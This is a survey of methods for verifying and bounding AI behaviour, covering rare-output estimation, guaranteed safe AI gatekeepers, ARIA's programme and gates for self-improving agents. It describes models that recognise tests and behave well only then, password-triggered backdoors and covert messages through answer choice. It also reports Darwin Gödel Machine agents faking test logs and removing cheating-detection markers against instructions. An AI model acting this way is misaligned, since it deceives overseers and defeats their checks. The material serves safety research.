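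The largest language models with public weights have around a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as GPT-2. Memory is one obstacle to verifying them. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note that standard bound propagation has to fit its large matrices onto a single GPU, and they adapt methods from large-scale training to spread the work over several.

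However, more hardware won't help with choosing the regions. Users change an input by typing different words, not by shifting the numbers that represent a fixed sentence by 0.002. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of just 20 tokens. For the output region, nobody knows how to write down the set of all answers that would help someone build a weapon.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

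The competition's tools search for a proof without information about what the weights are for. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether a proof takes less computation when it uses mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network carries out.

Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They wanted to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs, which allows for some mistakes. The obvious method is to run the network on all 64⁴ sequences, or about 17 million. That gives the exact accuracy, but with ten numbers instead of four there would be about 10¹⁸ sequences.

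Gross and colleagues found that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so the largest dominates. The networks then copy whichever number gets the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can therefore concentrate on sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (where the network gives its answer) and one other. For a more complicated sequence, the proof assumes the worst result among the matching simple ones.

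| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof requires about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it establishes is less than five percentage points lower. The third establishes a much lower accuracy. Some other proofs of about the same length, which treated the unexplained parts more crudely, established an accuracy of only 0.0003% for networks that are right more than 99.9% of the time.

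The bounds weaken because the weights also contain small irregularities that nobody can explain. A proof has to assume that these all push towards the wrong answer. Ten thousand errors of size 0.01 typically add up to about 1 if their signs are random, but to 100 in the worst case. In a deeper network, the worst case from each layer carries into the next. Gross and colleagues call these irregularities "structureless errors" and regard them as a key obstacle to extending the method.

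Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) later used the same approach. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a way to grade explanations of networks, since an accurate explanation gives a tight bound and a simple one gives a short proof. Such grading could be useful even where the bound is too weak to guarantee much about the network.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

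If the unexplained errors behave like random noise, researchers could treat them as noise and accept an estimate instead of a bound. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied ways to estimate the probability of outputs so rare that ordinary sampling would almost never produce them. By the 3/p rule, ruling out an output with a probability of one in a billion takes about 3 billion samples.

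The experiments used small language models with at most four layers, and the inputs were eight kinds of randomly generated text. Each method had to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next, for tokens that rank first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. The true frequencies came from running each model on about 4 billion inputs, but each method could use only about 65,000 runs.

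One family of methods, importance sampling, oversamples inputs that trigger the output and then corrects for the oversampling. For example, the faulty traffic controller turns both lights green after waiting 30 ticks in a row. If it waits with probability ½ at each tick, a run of 30 ticks triggers the fault with probability 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. If a simulated controller instead waits with probability 0.9, about 4.2% of its runs trigger the fault, or about 42 in a thousand. Each of those runs is (0.5/0.9)³⁰, or about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, times as likely in the original controller. Multiplying 0.042 by 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ gives about one in a billion, which matches the original probability.

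This works because we knew that waiting causes the fault. For a language model, a search procedure has to find what makes the output more likely. If the search finds no input that triggers the output, the estimate is zero, even though such inputs may exist.

The other family of methods extrapolates from the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs, so it doesn't require finding an input that produces the target token. Suppose the target token's score is on average 10 points below the top-scoring token's, with a standard deviation of 2. If the gap follows a bell curve, the target scores highest when the gap falls five standard deviations below its average, which happens about three times in ten million. A more elaborate version assumes that the model's final activations can be split into two independent parts. It recombines parts from different inputs, so that 65,000 runs yield about 4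 billion combinations.

Importance sampling did better overall than extrapolation. On one model, the best constant guess had an average error score of 6.5 (lower is better), the better extrapolation method scored 3.8, and the two importance samplers scored 2.2 and 3.3. But no method was best in every case, and extrapolation beat one of the importance samplers on some kinds of text.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) examines both weaknesses. Searching for inputs that produce the rarest targets often finds nothing. The extrapolation methods tend to overestimate the probability of rare events, because they treat dependent parts as independent and because extreme activations are more common than in a bell curve. The paper instead breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If one input in ten reaches a first warning level, one in ten of those reaches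 a second, and so on through six levels, the event has a probability of one in a million, and each step needs only a modest number of samples. The difficulty is finding a score that rises steadily as inputs get closer to causing the event.

All of these estimates apply to a stated distribution of inputs, and it is hard to state the distribution of what millions of users will type.

### Forecasting from a small sample of queries

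Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a sample of queries instead of a formula for generating them, and consider broader kinds of behaviour than a single token. A developer might test a few thousand queries before release and then serve billions. For each test query, Jones and colleagues calculate an elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. When the behaviour is a particular piece of text, they can multiply the probabilities of its tokens to measure a chance as small as one in a trillion without having to observe the behaviour.

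Jones and colleagues then look at the most dangerous queries in the sample. Engineers use extreme value theory to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. According to the theory, the largest values in a sample often follow a regular pattern as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues found that if p is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, −log p falls roughly as a power of n.

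Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 10⁻¹² probability of producing a bad response, and the worst of 10,000 has a 10⁻⁶ probability. The exponent has halved while the number of queries has grown a hundredfold. If the pattern holds, the worst of a million queries will have a probability of 10⁻³, and the worst of 100 million about 3%. A test of 10,000 queries would almost certainly have shown no bad responses, yet the trend predicts them after release.

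In the experiments, the forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and choosing power-seeking actions. The method is a real advance on counting failures because it also uses information from near misses. It assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the worst cases are more extreme versions of the ones already seen. The faulty traffic controller violates the second assumption because it works perfectly after 27, 28 and 29 ticks of waiting, so no trend in the milder cases points to the failure at 30. Misbehaviour would be just as hard to forecast in a language model secretly trained to misbehave when given a password.

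### When the model can recognise a test

Littlewood and Strigini's calculations assumed that test inputs resemble those in real use. Testers of an ordinary program can try to make the inputs more realistic without the program reacting to being tested. A capable language model may detect the remaining differences, such as an implausible company name or a task that resembles a published benchmark, and behave differently as a result. Training on examples of tests could be enough to cause this, without any intent to deceive.

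Suppose a model recognises a share d of the tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes n tests, only n(1 − d) of them tell us how it behaves in real use, so the usual limit on the failure rate becomes

3 / (n(1 − d))

If the model recognises none of 3,000 clean tests, the limit is one in 1,000. If it recognises 99% of them, only 30 tests count and the limit is one in ten. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit. The value of d is hard to measure, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

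Better statistics can't fix this, because elicitation probabilities measured on tests that the model recognises describe how it behaves during tests. Even if the curve fits perfectly, extrapolating to a billion queries predicts behaviour over a billion tests rather than in real use. Wu and Hilton's methods have the same problem if a model can tell their generated text from a user's, since an estimate that is accurate for the generated text may be wrong for users' queries.

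Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

When a proof covers a whole input region, a network can't pass by recognising which inputs a tester would try. The ACAS Xu results, for example, cover every combination of distances, angles and speeds in the stated ranges. Nobody can yet prove anything comparable about a large language model, but testers can make their tests harder to recognise by replaying queries from real use. This helps least with situations that have never arisen, such as a model's first real opportunity to disable the software that monitors it, because any version that testers can stage safely differs from the real one at least in being safe.

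## Proposals for AI with quantitative safety guarantees, 2023 to 2026

Nobody can yet prove much about a large language model, but people could check its proposed actions without verifying the model itself. For example, an opaque AI system could schedule power stations, provided that every schedule passes a check against a mathematical description of the grid before it takes effect. Since 2023 several researchers have proposed making AI safe this way, and a British government agency has funded an attempt.

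### From tamper-proof hardware to a general framework

In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that provably safe systems are "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI means AI that matches people at nearly every intellectual task. They wanted proofs that reach down to the physics of the machine, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware. (Reading one row of some memory chips over and over can flip bits in the neighbouring rows, and a proof about the software doesn't rule this out.)

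*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan in which engineers would start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a proof that it meets its specification and a way to reveal tampering. They would then combine these into larger systems whose proofs rely on the proofs of the parts. The products might include AI chips that work only in a permitted place or stop working after a set time, and DNA-synthesis machines that cannot make certain pathogens.

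Tegmark and Omohundro were among the 17 authors of the 2024 paper, which set out a more general framework called guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- **The world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- **The safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **The verifier** produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, as far as the world model goes.

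Without a world model, people can prove only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, as they did for the ACAS Xu networks.

Each component can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade the approaches to each one by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | Lowest levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: machine-learned causal models, tested against scientists' own; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws; 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
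| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: human judges; 2: plain language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic that uses neural networks to recognise some concepts; 5: rules written by AI, in parts that people audit | 6: hand-written rules for broad properties; 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: none; 1–3: tests, from improvised to randomised | 4–5: automated searches for failures; 6–7: searches that would cover every input if they ran for ever | 8: a known limit on what a finite search has missed; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

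A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. One system can mix levels of world model. In the traffic light example, the property "the controller never turns both lights green" holds whatever the drivers do, so it needs no world model and counts as level 5. The property "cars never collide" needs a model of drivers, which nobody can write at level 5, or probably even at level 4.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, whereas fewer than 0.4% per decade fail now that engineers have a better theory of them. The comparison supports using models, but engineers also had thousands of bridges to learn from, including those that collapsed.

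### A gatekeeper for a power grid

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, calls the checking system a gatekeeper. In this proposal, people and AI systems write the world model and the specification together, and people review every change. Another AI system searches for a proof, and a small, formally verified program checks the proof, much as Lean's kernel does. A gatekeeper can certify a whole controller before anyone switches it on, or each action separately.

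Suppose an AI system plans a town's electricity supply one hour at a time. The world model M makes these assumptions:

- Demand lies between 60 and 100 megawatts. M gives no probabilities within that range, so a proof has to cover every value.
- The town has two power stations. Either can supply 100 megawatts, and each has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any hour.
- A battery can also supply 100 megawatts for an hour, and has at most a 1 in 100 chance of failing.
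- Failures are independent, and engineers repair and recharge everything before the next hour.

The specification allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a blackout in any hour. The gatekeeper therefore admits a plan only if it comes with a proof that, for every demand d from 60 to 100,

P(blackout within the hour | M, plan, d) ≤ 10⁻⁴

| Plan | Highest chance of a blackout under M | Admitted? |
| --- | --- | --- |
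| Run both stations | 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ | yes |
| Run one station | 10⁻³ | no |
| Run one station and keep the battery ready | 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ | yes |

The AI system might well choose the third plan, which burns less fuel than the first. But if every plan only just met the limit, the town would have about a 58% chance of a blackout within a year.

A neural network that adjusts a real power grid every few seconds has too many possible actions to list. One kind of certificate for such systems, a supermartingale, gives every situation a score that is never negative, is at least 1 in any blackout, and never rises on average from one step to the next. The chance of a blackout is then at most the starting score, because otherwise the average score would have to rise.

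For a town that runs both stations, a suitable score is h/1,000,000, where h is the number of hours left in the day. An hour without a blackout lowers the score by one millionth. A blackout raises it to 1, but the chance of one in any hour is at most one in a million, so the score doesn't rise on average. The chance of a blackout in a day is therefore at most 24 in a million. Finding a score for a complicated grid is hard, but an AI system can do it, and checking the score is much easier.

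All of this is conditional on M. Suppose that about once in 2,000 hours a storm cuts the lines from both stations. Running both then carries a risk of about 5 in 10,000, five times the limit, although the certificate is still a correct proof about M. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for such errors. If the chance that M is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe under M is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

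(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in 100,000 per hour, that comes to about 92% over a year. Running both stations adds less than one percentage point of risk under M itself, so nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the world model.

For this reason, the framework includes a monitor that compares the real grid with M, and a simpler backup controller that takes over when the two differ. A backup is needed because switching the grid off would not be safe. The backup can also make the proof easier. The proof then only has to show that the backup could still rescue the grid after the next couple of steps, rather than that the AI system will keep the grid safe indefinitely.

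Runtime monitoring seems useful even with a guarantee, despite one critic's objection that a real guarantee would make it pointless. The guarantee depends on a condition, and the monitor checks whether that condition still holds. But the monitor has to detect a problem while the backup can still do something about it, and a storm may not leave enough time.

### Whether the models and data exist

Andrew Dickson argued that strong guarantees about the physical world need models and data that nobody has. Engineers formally verified the on-board software of the Perseverance Mars lander but proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

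Dickson thought the gap was much larger for the AI threats that worry people most. To predict exactly what a new virus does to a person, one would have to simulate the virus and the body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's starting state. When Google scientists mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes.

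Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, replied that a world model must be sound but need not be exact. It can allow for any demand between 60 and 100 megawatts without tracking every household. For the virus, Ammann proposed checking whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell by interacting with the proteins on the cell's surface. If none could, the virus could be judged harmless without simulating a body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is the usual drawback of over-approximation.

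This answers Dickson's point about exact simulation, but the virus check is still far beyond current science, as Ammann acknowledged. The check also covers only one route to harm. Dickson had mentioned another, inserting the DNA directly into a cell with gene-editing tools.

In the example of the town's electricity, the figure of 1 in 1,000 for each station is an estimate. By the 3/p rule, about four months without a failure would support it, but directly confirming that both stations fail together less than once in a million hours would take about 340 years. The proof avoids the need for this test by assuming that failures are independent. A more cautious model would allow for the stations and the battery always failing together, with a chance of 1 in 1,000, but then the gatekeeper could not admit any plan. So a model may be useful only if it makes an assumption that nobody can test, which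 leaves its soundness in doubt. Engineers can reduce this doubt by studying what might make both stations fail at once, which is feasible for a power grid but much harder for a virus or an economy.

Dickson also doubted that AI would help soon enough, because experts have already spent millions of hours on physics and biology, and AI systems that only match them might not change much. Ammann expected AI assistants to help experts write models, with people auditing the results. AI has since made proofs far easier to produce, but Dickson had already granted that it would help with them. Its ability to produce trustworthy models of messy systems is still mostly untested.

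Dickson also objected that a buyer who receives a proof about a DNA-synthesis machine can check the proof, but cannot easily tell whether it describes the machine on the bench. This objection applies to narrow systems as much as to general ones, and the check is even harder for someone who uses a chatbot over the internet. Ammann suggested cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, but conceded that people would also have to trust the hardware. Ammann still listed the problem as an open challenge in 2026.

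### Whether the difficulty has only moved

In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users. Ammann largely agreed with the argument, but replied that the framework doesn't require anyone to verify such a model. In the town example, the gatekeeper checks the plan without examining the model's weights.

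Hatfield-Dodds's main objection was that the framework moves the problem into the world model instead of solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent that time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues' answer to this kind of argument was that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that with a world model they are at least written down where regulators and other outsiders can challenge them. That is true, but it shows only that a world model is better than unstated assumptions. Threat modelling also produces a written list of assumptions, and it takes much less work.

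The extra work is worthwhile when the assumptions are roughly right and their consequences are hard to see. Engineers already have good models of power grids, for example, and an exhaustive check would find an unlucky combination of failures that a person reading a list of threats could easily miss. For a general assistant, most of the danger comes from things that nobody has modelled, so Hatfield-Dodds's advice seems better there.

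Dalrymple and colleagues also argued that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then accurate world models must be possible. But such a system needs only one plan that works, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every plan the gatekeeper might let through. The system's knowledge might also be stored in its weights in a form that no auditor can read.

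### Models of people

Ammann wrote that the approach was meant for AI systems that might be unsafe to talk to because they could model and exploit human psychology. Commenters asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it.

The framework suggests modelling people as nondeterministic, which means listing what they might do without giving probabilities. Suppose the AI system sends its plans to a human operator with a written explanation. If the model allows the operator to do anything, including shutting down both stations, no plan is provably safe. If the model assumes that the operator follows the rulebook, the plans can be proved safe, but a persuasive explanation might get the operator to break the rules.

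Ammann's best answer is to restrict what the AI system can communicate. If a million schedules are equally good, the system could use its choice among them to send a hidden message of about 20 bits. If the gatekeeper also requires a proof that the answer is the only correct one, the system can only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. This could work for finding the cheapest schedule, with a fixed rule to break ties, but not for advice, essays or conversation, which have no single correct answer.

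Ammann accepted that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for any problem that depends on what particular individuals do. Critics complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to show that the idea is feasible, but powerful general AI to show why it matters. The complaint seems fair, because the 2024 framework's examples include a medical agent that would need a model of the human body and a climate agent that would design ways to stabilise the whole climate.

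Ammann instead bases the case for the approach on many narrow systems. Verified software and controllers could protect power, water and communications, limiting the damage a hostile AI system or person could do. None of the objections rules this out. These protections would make the world more resistant to dangerous general agents, but they would not bound what those agents do.

### ARIA's attempt to build it

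One critic called guaranteed safe AI vaporware and asked for a demonstration. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had already started a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to provide one. David Dalrymple directed the programme.

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis divided the programme into three areas, each meant to refute a common doubt. Work on tooling would show that people can formally specify safety in the real world. Work on machine learning would show that AI systems can meet such specifications and still perform well, and work on applications would show that organisations would use these systems. The programme aimed for at least one demonstration, perhaps in balancing an electricity grid, in which a certified system beat existing methods and would be worth billions of pounds if fully deployed.

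Dalrymple also hoped that, if gatekeepers worked, governments and companies might agree to use the most powerful AI only behind them. In the thesis, Dalrymple estimated that such an agreement could hold if the approach made the world safe from rogue AI in less than 15 years and meanwhile provided more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

Early application projects were modest. The University of Oxford (2025) announced a project to check AI systems for business processes against probabilistic models. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built models of those chains.

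The machine-learning area never got fully under way. ARIA had planned to grant £18 million to one non-profit organisation, with applications due by 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple said the selection would more likely than not have ended with no winner. General AI models had improved faster than expected, and would probably soon acquire the needed skills without a special team. ARIA stopped the selection and moved the £18 million to tooling.

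In 2026 ARIA also dropped its planned second round of applications to physical systems, and Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director. ARIA had originally planned to show that a gatekeeper is a much safer way to use powerful AI than an ordinary chat interface. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI that is used through it. Hatfield-Dodds had made the related point that anyone could turn an AI that only builds tools into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers.

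In the May 2026 *Safeguarded AI* thesis, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient. Ammann still envisages certified controllers with monitors and backups, but only after work on cybersecurity.

### The turn to cybersecurity

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, explains why the agency expects proofs to work better against network attacks on software. An attacker who can only send data over a network has to find an input that makes the software do something its designers didn't intend. If people can specify everything the software may do and prove that it does nothing else, no such input exists. The proof requires a model of the computer but not of the weather or the human body.

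ARIA's argument doesn't cover attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems, compromise suppliers or measure physical signals from the hardware. ARIA cites estimates that the attacks that proofs could stop account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

The programme tests its assumptions in eight-week cycles. Teams build and verify a component for six weeks, a separate red team tries to break it in the seventh, and everyone reviews the results and chooses a new target in the eighth. A successful attack on a component with a valid proof would reveal a fault in the specification, the threat model or the trusted base.

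ARIA has since funded eight projects, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Teams that started on the planned date of 1 September had time for only one full cycle by early December, which is too little to judge the programme. Outside the programme, The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* describes a four-week project in which AI tools verified key parts of the encryption protocol used by the messaging app Signal.

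Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both support verifying software, but they doubted that anyone could prove useful bounds on what AI systems do in the physical world. Good results from the eight teams would be valuable but would not settle that dispute, and ARIA cancelled the funding round that would have tested it most directly. A certified controller on a real grid would provide much better evidence, especially if its operators published how often the grid did something the world model had ruled out, since that would replace the guess for ε with a measurement.

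## Checking each update of a self-improving system

A certificate for a grid controller does not cover that controller's replacement. A system that keeps rewriting itself therefore needs an update gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change. The gate in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof, which usually cannot be obtained. The self-improving systems built so far mostly rely on tests.

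### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that edits its own code. The agent is a language model inside a Python program that supplies its tools and instructions. It can rewrite the program but not the model. The first version could only run commands and edit files. Each round then works like this:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
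2. That agent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a feature to add.
3. It edits a copy of its own code to add the feature, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, and the most promising agents attempt up to 190 more tasks.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first version. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools, and had learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. These features also helped when the agents used other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first version solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best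 one 59.5%. When Zhang and colleagues had the first version make all the changes, progress soon tapered off, so the agents' improvements to themselves helped them make further ones.

The tests establish much less than a Gödel machine's proof would. They estimate how well an agent does on a few dozen tasks, and picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to favour a lucky agent. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, but 30.7% on the full benchmark.

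The archive admits any agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score at first, so a gate that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system that Ren and colleagues describe, addresses this problem by judging an agent by its whole line of descendants.

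### Gamed measures

A benchmark score is a measurable proxy for the quality people care about. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, from Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, reports two ways agents raised such a score or passed a check without doing the work. In one, an agent wrote a fake log showing that it had run its tests and that they had passed. The log then became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its changes as already tested.

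The researchers next asked the system to stop agents from inventing the output of tools. They scored agents on how often they did this, and had added markers to detect it. Some agents solved the problem, but others removed the markers, against explicit instructions, and one of these got a perfect score. The researchers caught the removal because the archive records every change.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* calls reward hacking a central failure mode of systems that repeatedly optimise code. It studies thousands of runs in which agents tuned programs for graphics processors or improved algorithms, and checks the results on a separate set of realistic tasks.

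Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox with time limits, and the agents could not change the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive. Some other systems relax that last restriction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, whose procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

### How small risks add up

A gate's errors accumulate like flaws in a series of safety arguments. If each change has an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful and getting through the gate, the chance that at least one harmful change gets through is about 8% over the 80 changes in a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, 63% over 1,000 changes, and more than 99.99% over 10,000. Someone who notices the harm can restore an earlier version from an archive, but that doesn't undo what the system did in the meantime.

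If the risk of accepting a harmful change is the same for every update, one will get through eventually. The total risk can stay small only if the risk per update keeps falling. If the risks of all the updates, however many there are, add up to 5%, the chance of ever accepting a harmful change is at most 5%, even if the errors aren't independent.

### Why no automatic gate can be perfect

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that a perfect gate, which would avoid the problem, cannot exist, at least if it has to work for every possible program.

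In one simple model, each version of a system is a program that scores 1 if it eventually prints 1 and stops when its input is 0, and scores 0 otherwise. A gate V takes the current program p and a proposed program q, always halts, and outputs "accept" or "reject". V is sound if it accepts q only when q scores higher than p, and complete if it accepts every such q.

Suppose V is both. Let p be a program that prints 0 and stops, so it scores 0. Now let q be a program that does this:

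- Run V on p and q.
- If V accepts q, print 0 and stop.
- If V rejects q, print 1 and stop.

Stephen Kleene proved that a program can include its own text in a calculation, so q is a legitimate program. It always halts because V does. If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement, so V is unsound. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so V is incomplete.

The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, provided some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, but their proof adds a specific program that defeats the gate by predicting its decision and behaving badly if accepted, much as an agent might game an evaluator.

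A weaker requirement is that the gate find one improvement whenever the proposals include one, instead of judging every proposal. Moser and colleagues show that this is impossible too, even if the gate can read the code of the program that generates the proposals. Their generator proposes one new program, q, and otherwise proposes p again. The program q computes which proposal the gate will pick. If the gate picks q, then q prints 0, which makes it no better than p. If the gate picks p or nothing, then q prints 1, and the gate has missed an improvement.

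Randomness doesn't help either, although q can no longer predict the decision. Suppose a gate flips coins, always halts however they land, and is right at least two thirds of the time on every pair of programs. A deterministic program could then go through all the possible coin flips, add up the probability that the gate accepts, and accept if this is at least one half. That program would be a perfect gate, which cannot exist. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but the gate still fails on q. Someone who sees enough of the gate's decisions may also learn to predict them.

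The first proof's example of a missed improvement, q, is an improvement only as long as the gate rejects it, so nobody would gain by accepting it. The theorem therefore matters more as a reason not to expect one automatic check to be right about everything than as a limit on progress.

### Bounded tests and the drift they allow

Guarantees are possible again if the gate measures only what a program does within a time limit. Suppose a program's bounded score is 1 if it prints 1 and stops within T steps, and 0 otherwise. A search can run each program in a finite list of proposals for T steps and pick one that scores higher than the current program. If the search also limits the time for generating each proposal, it always halts, picks only a program that raises the bounded score, and finds one whenever the list contains one.

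The earlier trick fails because q has to run the gate before it can print anything. The gate runs each candidate for up to T steps, so running it takes more than T steps, and q runs out of time and scores 0.

However, the guarantee covers only the bounded score, which is a proxy for the true score. The true score counts the tasks that a version eventually solves, and the bounded score counts those it solves within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which each update raises the bounded score but lowers the true score. Here is their construction with six tasks.

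| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Never solved | Measured score | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow task fast and leaves the system unable to do another. The gate's test ends before slow tasks finish, so it measures the gain but not the loss. After three updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 3, but the system has lost half its abilities.

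No program here predicts the gate or tries to deceive it, so this could happen to an honest system whose developers use a timeout. A longer time limit reveals the loss at once. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest using a short limit for each update and repeating the evaluation with a longer one from time to time. It is an open question how quickly a system could drift if its proposals adapted to that schedule.

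The same can happen with any quality the tests leave out. For example, an agent might sacrifice code clarity for speed on the benchmark, and a longer time limit wouldn't reveal that.

### What the theorems leave open

The impossibility results apply to gates that must be both sound and complete for all programs. They don't rule out self-improvement, or a gate that works well for a restricted kind of update. Moser and colleagues mention update languages in which an update's effect on the score is decidable, and gates with more computing power than the system that proposes the updates.

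A gate can also give up completeness. If it accepts a change only when a reliable checker has verified a proof that the change is an improvement, it is sound and always halts. The Gödel machine works this way. But such a gate misses infinitely many real improvements. For example, a program that just prints 1 improves on every program except those that print 1 and stop, but no sound system of axioms can prove this improvement in every case where it holds.

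For safety, missing some improvements is acceptable. The practical problem is defining "improvement" or "safe" for a real system precisely enough to prove that an update meets the definition.

The theorems also don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a program that always halts with an answer. Moser and colleagues recommend basing some decisions on judgement from outside the loop, but the theorems don't show that people judge updates better than programs do. A reviewer with ten minutes to check a 2,000-line change will probably use a few rules of thumb, and a system that sees enough of the reviewer's decisions could learn to satisfy those rules.

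### An error budget for tests

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, accept that tests can be wrong and try to limit how often. They fix a total error budget, say 5%, for the whole life of the system, and allow the k-th test an error probability of

0.05 / (k(k + 1))

That is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. If the sequence continues forever, the numbers add up to exactly 5%. So the system has at most a 5% chance of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement, no matter how many changes it tests.

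A test can work like a series of bets. It starts with one dollar and compares the new version with the current one on a series of random examples. Each time, it bets a fifth of its money on the new version. The bet wins if only the new version gets the example right, loses if only the current version does, and is returned if both or neither do. If the new version is no better on average, the money doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. For the first test, the gate can therefore accept the change as soon as the money reaches $40.

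The guarantee needs several conditions:

- The system must choose the new version before it sees the examples that will test it.
- The examples must be random draws from the distribution that people care about.
- Every test must use up its share of the budget, even if the change fails or the test breaks off early.
- The system must not be able to alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget.

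If the same score applies throughout, there is at least a 95% chance that the system never gets worse by that score, though the score is still a proxy. An agent that removes the markers used to detect cheating violates the last condition, and no error budget can correct for that.

### What the statistical tests cost

In the main simulation, a program could switch between seven settings for computing integrals numerically. Wu and colleagues ran each rule 2,000 times, with 40 proposals per run, and counted a task as solved if the error was at most 0.001.

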